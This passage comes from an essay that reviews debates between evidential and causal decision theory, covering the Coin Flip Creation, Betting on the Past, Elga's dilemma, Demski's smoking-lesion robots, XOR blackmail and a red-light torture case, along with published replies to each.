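Another commenter on the original essay was wary of the problem because not every agent can face it. If Bob always one-boxes, Omega can't put him in the tails case. But any agent can face Newcomb's problem, whatever procedure it follows, which makes the results easier to compare. Vladimir Nesov's argument for one-boxing also started from the fact that Coin Flip Creation excludes some agents, but Nesov treated this as something an agent could exploit.

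A commenter on Heighn's post couldn't see why anyone found the Coin Flip Creation interesting, arguing that a game that can modify the players can make any theory look bad. Heighn replied that people had agreed with the essay in its comments, and that its argument from determinism sounded clever but was wrong.

### Betting on the Past

A better test of Treutlein's position would not interfere with the agent's mind. Treutlein's essay mentions, without naming it, a somewhat similar thought experiment that Arif Ahmed published in 2014. This is almost certainly Betting on the Past, from Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which Treutlein later discussed on the same forum.

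Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P on it, and Alice must choose one of two bets on whether P is true. According to P, the world was at some past time in a state that would lead Alice to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suppose Alice is certain that determinism is true. If she takes Bet 2, the past must have caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. EDT therefore favours Bet 2.

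A causal reasoner treats the past as fixed. If p is the probability that P is true, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, so CDT favours it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, derives the same values for a version in which the agent bets by raising or not raising an arm. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014) concludes that CDT is refuted, because it recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win.

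As in the Coin Flip Creation, a past event fixes both the act and the payoff, and half of the outcomes in the table never occur. But nobody has tampered with Alice. She can listen to advice, and it makes a difference. If the three gurus' pupils faced this problem, those who followed EDT would each win $1 and those who followed CDT would each lose $1. A causalist could object, as Wells does about Newcomb's problem, that people who take Bet 2 have the better opportunity because P is true for them and Bet 1 would have paid $10, but under determinism nobody ever collects that $10.

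So Betting on the Past gives EDT a stronger case against CDT than the Coin Flip Creation does, but it may be less useful against logical decision theories. When Treutlein raised it on LessWrong, a defender of updateless decision theory (UDT) replied that UDT also takes Bet 2.

### How causalists reply

Some causalists accept Bet 1. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (EDC, ch. 5), thinks that Ahmed's example, properly set out, is just Newcomb's problem. As Ahmed first words it, Alice can make P false just by taking Bet 1, because the past can't have caused her to take Bet 2 if she didn't take it. P is then within her control, so CDT also implies that she should take Bet 2. CDT has the same implication if Bob settles the bet by watching what Alice does, because the payoff then depends on her act and not on the distant past.

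Schwarz's own version removes both flaws. You strongly want the world 10,000 years ago to have been in a state that, under certain deterministic laws, entails that you will lower your hand. You also enjoy raising your hand. The ancient state amounts to a prediction you can't influence, and to the extent that Schwarz has an intuition, it is to raise your hand and enjoy it. Treutlein had suggested a similar repair, in which a perfect predictor writes a note about the state of the world a century in advance and the note settles the bet. Treutlein thought CDT would clearly "two-box" in that version. If Schwarz is right, people who already two-box in Newcomb's problem have no new reason to change their minds.

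Schwarz is more troubled by a companion case about the laws of nature. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, combines the two cases into a dilemma. In the first, you have good evidence for a deterministic theory D. Someone asks whether D is true, and you care only about answering truthfully. You raise your hand to endorse D and keep it down to deny it. Surely you should raise it. In the second, H is the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You hope that H is true, but you would also slightly prefer to keep your hand down. This has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so a causalist should keep it down.

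Elga proves that no theory of a very broad kind can give both answers. These theories value an act by supposing that you perform it and averaging over what might then be the case. EDT and the standard versions of CDT all work this way, and differ only in how they suppose. The proof is short:

1. To endorse D in the first case, you must think D more likely to be true if you raise your hand than false if you don't. In symbols, P(D, supposing you raise) > P(not D, supposing you don't).
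2. To keep your hand down in the second case however much you care about H, you must think H no more likely if you raise your hand than if you don't, so P(H, supposing you raise) ≤ P(H, supposing you don't).
3. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true too, so P(D, supposing you raise) ≤ P(H, supposing you raise).
4. If you don't raise your hand and H is true, D must be false, so P(H, supposing you don't) ≤ P(not D, supposing you don't).
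5. Steps 2 to 4 together contradict step 1.

Schwarz explained the underlying difficulty in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014). You control neither the past nor the laws, so CDT seems to require you to hold both fixed. But if the laws are deterministic, the two together entail what you will do, leaving nothing to vary. EDT avoids the dilemma by rejecting the causal answer in the second case. Elga, a causalist, sees viable ways to reject each of the conflicting claims but would rather not have to choose.

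One reply is that an agent's probabilities needn't be the same in both cases. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, points out that people revise their expectations about what they will do as they deliberate, and that what they are offered can affect how they revise them. You might begin both cases with the same beliefs, then become more confident that you will raise your hand in the first and that you won't in the second. By the time you act, your probabilities differ between the cases, and Elga's proof applies only to a single set of probabilities. If you faced both cases at once, you would add up the payoffs and usually no longer have a Newcomb problem. This reply makes the two causal answers consistent, but CDT still recommends Bet 1 to Alice.

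Other causalists deny that there is anything to recommend. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) write in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce have both argued that cases like Alice's are not real decisions. Joyce, whose version is more careful, argues that if the states you are considering already entail what you will do, you are working out a fact about yourself and not choosing. This resembles Heighn's complaint about the Coin Flip Creation.

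Sandgren and Williamson reply that we can still give better and worse advice. Suppose there are three possible pasts. One makes you take the second bet, which pays you $100. The other two make you take the first bet, which costs you $100 in one and pays you $200 in the other. Barbara is practically certain that the real past is the one where the first bet costs $100, and Ian that it is the one where the first bet pays $200. Barbara should take the second bet and Ian the first, and it would be unhelpful to tell them both that decision theory gives no advice.

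They revise CDT by first discarding any outcome that you know could come about only through a violation of the laws of nature, then applying CDT to the rest. Taking Bet 1 while P is true, or Bet 2 while P is false, would violate those laws. That leaves a loss of $1 from Bet 1 and a gain of $1 from Bet 2, so Alice should take Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, a mistaken prediction normally violates no law of nature, so the revised theory still recommends two-boxing. Kment proposes following EDT to the extent that you think facts outside your influence determine your act, and CDT to the extent that you think they don't. This also favours Bet 2, though it departs from standard CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

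If Omega's programming makes it physically impossible to act against the coin, both revised theories seem to recommend one-boxing in the Coin Flip Creation. Sandgren and Williamson's rule would discard the cases of one-boxing after tails and two-boxing after heads, leaving a choice between one-boxing for $1,000,000 and two-boxing for $1,000. Treutlein had hoped for a problem that every causal theory gets wrong, and this would not be one. A causalist who one-boxed for this reason could still smoke in the Smoking Lesion, as long as the lesion only makes smoking likely and no law of nature rules out smoking without it.

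## Does the verdict carry over to smoking and medicine?

Treutlein's argument applies to medicine only through its second step, the claim that the coin and the lesion pose the same problem. One commenter under *Did EDT get it right all along?* worried that, by this step, if EDT is right in stories about a perfect predictor, it is right in general, and patients should choose treatments by confounded correlations and ignore what the treatments do. A correlation is confounded when a third factor influences both of the correlated variables, as the gene does in the chewing gum story.

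The commenter added that the argument works just as well in reverse. Treutlein starts from the verdict that one-boxing is correct and favours EDT because it recommends one-boxing, but someone else could start from the verdict that chewing the gum is correct and reject EDT because it recommends against chewing. The commenter wanted Treutlein to show instead that EDT serves patients well when Omega isn't involved.

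### Whom does the study describe?

Treutlein's reply to Nesov also answers the first complaint, because an EDT agent disregards a study's figures if the participants reasoned differently from the agent or didn't know the findings.

Suppose the participants in the gum story had never heard of the gene and chewed gum or didn't as they pleased, while you have read the study and are deciding by expected value. Unless the gene also influences people who decide that way, your choice isn't evidence about your genes, and EDT recommends chewing the gum, as CDT does. The case is simpler for a doctor advising a patient, because the patient's gene doesn't influence the doctor's advice.

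*Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* (2017), an essay informed by discussions with Treutlein, considers a similar objection. People who go to the doctor are more likely to be ill than people who stay at home, so EDT supposedly recommends staying at home. The tickle defence applies again, because you already know how you feel, and given that knowledge, going to the doctor is no further sign of illness.

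The essay also suggests testing whether someone really accepts the correlation in one of these stories by asking if they would bet at the story's odds after acting but before learning the outcome. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can pass this test, since they would bet that the opaque box is empty after asking for both boxes. But someone who has just lit a cigarette in the Smoking Lesion, or sat down in a waiting room, may not feel any more likely to be ill. Such a person accepts the stated probabilities in words but privately doubts that they apply. The essay suggests this may be why people are more open to EDT's answer in the Coin Flip Creation, where there is less room for such doubts.

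So EDT doesn't have to give patients terrible advice, but this defence also means that Treutlein's conclusion applies to much less of medicine than it first seems to. EDT and CDT disagree about a treatment only if the correlation persists among people who know what you know and reason as you do. Omega guarantees this in the Coin Flip Creation, but an ordinary study of smokers gives little reason to expect it.

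### Could evidential agents produce the statistics?

Treutlein argued that the Smoking Lesion seems to count against EDT because the problem is ambiguous, and later in 2017 the decision theorist Abram Demski made a related criticism in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. The classic problem assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. But if the people in the problem follow EDT and know about the lesion, they won't be inclined to smoke whether or not they have it, so they couldn't produce the statistics that are supposed to worry them.

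A population of causal reasoners has the same difficulty, because they would all smoke. To keep the correlation, the story has to include people who don't consistently follow either theory. A follower of EDT can then ask why those people's habits should be evidence about the follower's own genes.

The same problem arises if you imagine making the choice many times. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and you are born again and again, each time free to smoke or not. If you decide never to smoke and the correlation holds, you will be born without the lesion every time, even though half the population has it. Your choice would then seem to give you a kind of control over whether you have the lesion, and abstaining would no longer look so foolish. This result follows unless you are made to smoke about half the time or the correlation fails when people choose freely.

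The Coin Flip Creation uses the first of these solutions. Omega makes about half of its creatures one-box, whatever theory they believe in, so their choices still correlate with the coin flip. This makes Treutlein's problem better specified than the Smoking Lesion, but it requires Omega to interfere with the choice, which critics objected to.

### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski wanted a version of the smoking lesion problem that evidential agents could actually face. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

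| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this, but they don't know which kind they are. Each robot has one component that holds its beliefs and another that uses its utility function to calculate the value of each act. The first component can't observe the utility function or the calculation, so a robot can learn what it likes only from what it does. This blocks the tickle defence.

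For a smoke-lover that follows EDT, smoking adds 10 to the outcome's value but may be evidence that the robot is on the hunter's list. Smoking is worth 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoking), and abstaining is worth −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstaining). The robot therefore smokes only if smoking raises the probability that it is a smoke-lover by less than ten percentage points.

Suppose every robot also experiments by smoking at random 1% of the time. If that were the only smoking, it would carry no information, and smoke-lovers would decide to smoke. If all smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be an almost certain sign of destruction, and they would decide to abstain. The population settles between these extremes, at a point that a commenter calculated and checked with a simulation. With equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time, one and a half times as often as they would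 from experiments alone. About 60% of smokers are then smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of abstainers, and a smoke-lover values both acts at about −50.

So smoke-lovers that follow EDT almost always abstain, but the hunter destroys them anyway, and they end up with −100. Those that follow CDT smoke and end up with −90. Robots of the other kind abstain under both theories, except in the experiments. This comparison is fairer than one between one-boxers and two-boxers, because the hunter treats followers of the two theories alike. In the story of the three gurus, every pair of pupils did equally well, but here the causal guru's pupils would do better.

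Demski also argued that updateless reasoning doesn't help the robots, because they have no earlier, more ignorant standpoint that would be useful to return to. A commenter suggested that they could choose to become causal agents with access to their own utility functions. Another reply was that robots that dislike smoking would refuse, because they don't know their own tastes and would fear becoming causal agents that smoke.

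### Treutlein's counterexample to CDT

Treutlein answered in the comments with different payoffs for the same kind of robot. These robots don't care whether they live or die. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking but later loses 100 from the illness it causes, unless the hunter destroys the robot first. For other robots, smoking is always worth −100. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT and thinks it is equally likely to be either kind of robot values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains and gets 0. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that the other kind of robot would never choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. In that case the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill, and smoking is worth about 10. It smokes and gets 10.

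One commenter defended CDT by retelling the problem with a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. The commenter argued that you shouldn't pick it up if you can't tell which you are and may well be evil. A good person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and infer that it was safe, but the commenter objected that this brings in information the problem excludes.

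Treutlein thought an inconsistency in the calculation caused the trouble in both robot stories. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other kind of robot, but still values that possibility by a smoke-lover's tastes. It could instead value each possibility by the tastes it would have if that possibility were true. In Demski's original story, both kinds of robot would then value smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining at −50. They would all smoke, so smoking would no longer be evidence of anything, and EDT and CDT would agree.

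Demski called the counterexample excellent and proposed a compromise. For each act, an agent would update its beliefs as if it had chosen that act, then calculate how much better the act is than the alternative under those beliefs. The agent would choose the act with the larger gain. Treutlein showed that this fails in the new case, and Demski conceded the point. Smoking has a gain of about 10 for a smoke-lover, but if abstaining leaves the agent 50% confident that it is a smoke-lover, abstaining has a gain of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 90 = 40, so the agent would abstain.

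That October, Demski wrote of having almost abandoned CDT, partly because of Treutlein's comment. Demski now thought that EDT confuses evidence with influence, and that CDT discards the evidence along with the influence. Under a revised rule, an act must be causally best given the news that you will choose it. This rule tells smoke-lovers to smoke in the original robot problem. In Treutlein's version, it permits a smoke-lover to smoke if it expects to smoke and to abstain if it expects to abstain, but doesn't choose between these answers.

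The robot example is the clearest form of the lesion argument against EDT, but it depends on agents that act on desires they cannot observe. Demski admitted that this was bad design, but said it was not an unrealistic picture of future AI systems or of people's ignorance about their own values. Treutlein's reply shows that CDT can also fail for agents of this kind, so it is hard to treat them as a problem for EDT alone.

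### Blackmail

Demski had come to think that the main argument against EDT was XOR blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, your house may have termites, which would cost you $1 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether it does sends you a letter asking for $1,000. In the letter, the predictor truthfully explains that they send it only if either you have termites or you will pay on receiving it, but not both.

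Suppose you get the letter. If you pay, you can't have termites, so you lose $1,000. If you refuse, you must have them, so you lose $1 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying doesn't remove any termites.

An updateless EDT agent refuses to pay because it chooses the policy with the best expected outcome before any letter arrives. If 1% of houses have termites, people who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, all of it from termites. People who would pay lose the same $10,000, plus another $990 on average because they get a letter and pay whenever they have no termites. Demski concluded that XOR blackmail gives no reason to prefer CDT to EDT if we want an updateless theory anyway.

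Treutlein's essay mentions evidential blackmail, a related problem in which someone uses compromising information to extract money from EDT agents. Treutlein thought that this problem, too, exploited EDT's lack of updatelessness, and put off the question of whether to pay if you already have the information and made no commitment beforehand.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), which links to Treutlein's essay, defends ordinary EDT and accepts its answers in both the Smoking Lesion and XOR blackmail. Once you hold a perfect predictor's letter, you logically cannot both refuse to pay and have no termites. An EDT agent who considers the problem before receiving a letter can still commit to refusing.

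DiGiovanni makes the same argument about a pair of bets that together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that pays $17 if a fair coin lands heads and costs her $14 if it lands tails. She then sleeps, waking once on heads and twice on tails, and can't tell the awakenings apart. Each time she wakes, she is offered a second bet, which costs $19 on heads and pays $6 on tails. If she takes every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

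On Sunday, the first bet is worth $1.50 on average. On one common view of such cases, Beauty should assign tails a probability of two thirds when she wakes. If she follows EDT, she also reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts on both awakenings after tails. She therefore values the second bet at (1/3) × (−$19) + (2/3) × $12, or about $1.67, and takes it.

DiGiovanni answers that EDT would have Beauty commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet, if she could. If she made no commitment, she has no reason when she wakes to act as if it were still Sunday, because the second bet is good by her present beliefs. A commenter found it strange that this way of reasoning could be correct if most agents, given the chance, would modify themselves to stop using it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents would be bound by earlier decisions, unlike an agent who has made no such commitment.

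### Paying for a red light

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer a case where this defense is harder to make. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before any torture, they show him a light in each of two rounds. The light normally has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

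John now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. If he is someone who pays, red lights are more common, and each one is weaker evidence of tails:

| Chance of a red light if John pays | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Round 2 | 99% | 19% |
| Average | 94.5% | 14.5% |

If he pays, his probability of torture is therefore 94.5 / (94.5 + 14.5), or about 86.7%. If he doesn't, it is 90%. John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so EDT recommends paying, though paying does nothing to prevent the torture.

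Isaacs and Levinstein get these figures from a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. Without that detail, some philosophers would treat the red light only as evidence that he sees red at least once, which would make the two probabilities equal.

The tickle defence doesn't help, because John's actual choice, rather than an inclination he can notice beforehand, affects how often he sees red. Isaacs and Levinstein also consider the case an improvement on Wells's game with the light, in which the evidential and causal agents expect different things of themselves and so don't face quite the same problem.

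The case also makes a favourite argument for EDT, that people who choose as it recommends end up better off, count against it. Even in XOR blackmail, an evidentialist can say that nobody who pays after getting the letter has termites. But here, among people who see at least one red light, about 84% get tortured, whether they pay or not. Payers see more red lights, so there is less torture per red light. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts your migraines to send you false warnings as well, so that each warning is less worrying.

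An updateless EDT agent wouldn't pay, because before the first light the probability of torture is 50% under either policy, and paying costs money. Isaacs and Levinstein direct their criticism at classic EDT, and grant that classic EDT might also avoid it by requiring that an act remain the best choice once you are confident of performing it. Someone who follows DiGiovanni could accept the evidential answer and add that John should have committed himself earlier. But no group of payers fares better than the people who refuse, so they couldn't cite one in defence of that answer.

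### Is a verdict a reason?

*How to not do decision theory backwards*, an essay from March 2026, rejects choosing a decision theory by its answers to cases. In its example, a friend can't work out the odds of a casino game but feels sure they should play, and so decides that the winning outcomes must be more likely. This reasoning is backwards, because the odds should determine whether to play.

The essay argues that the same mistake occurs in decision theory. To judge that you should smoke is to claim that you have good reasons for smoking, so the judgement can't itself be one of those reasons. It can only help you find them. For example, the intuition in favour of smoking points to the idea that decisions shouldn't be about managing the news. Whether that idea is convincing in its own right is a separate question. An intuition might also reflect good reasons that nobody has put into words,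 but the essay argues that there is little evidence that intuitions about such unusual cases do so reliably.

The essay applies this criticism to Treutlein directly. Its examples include Treutlein's statement that the Coin Flip Creation is meant to be a problem that EDT gets right and its rivals get wrong, and Demski's description of the smoking robots as a case that CDT solves correctly.

The criticism of the first step of Treutlein's argument is fair insofar as that step relies on the feeling that one-boxing must be right. Treutlein also gives a reason, that all one-boxers become rich, though Wells and the story of the gurus cast doubt on it. But the most common argument against EDT in medical cases also starts from a verdict, that you should obviously smoke or chew the gum. Anyone who rules out such arguments can't use the Smoking Lesion to refute EDT, and then Treutlein doesn't need a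 counterexample to answer it.
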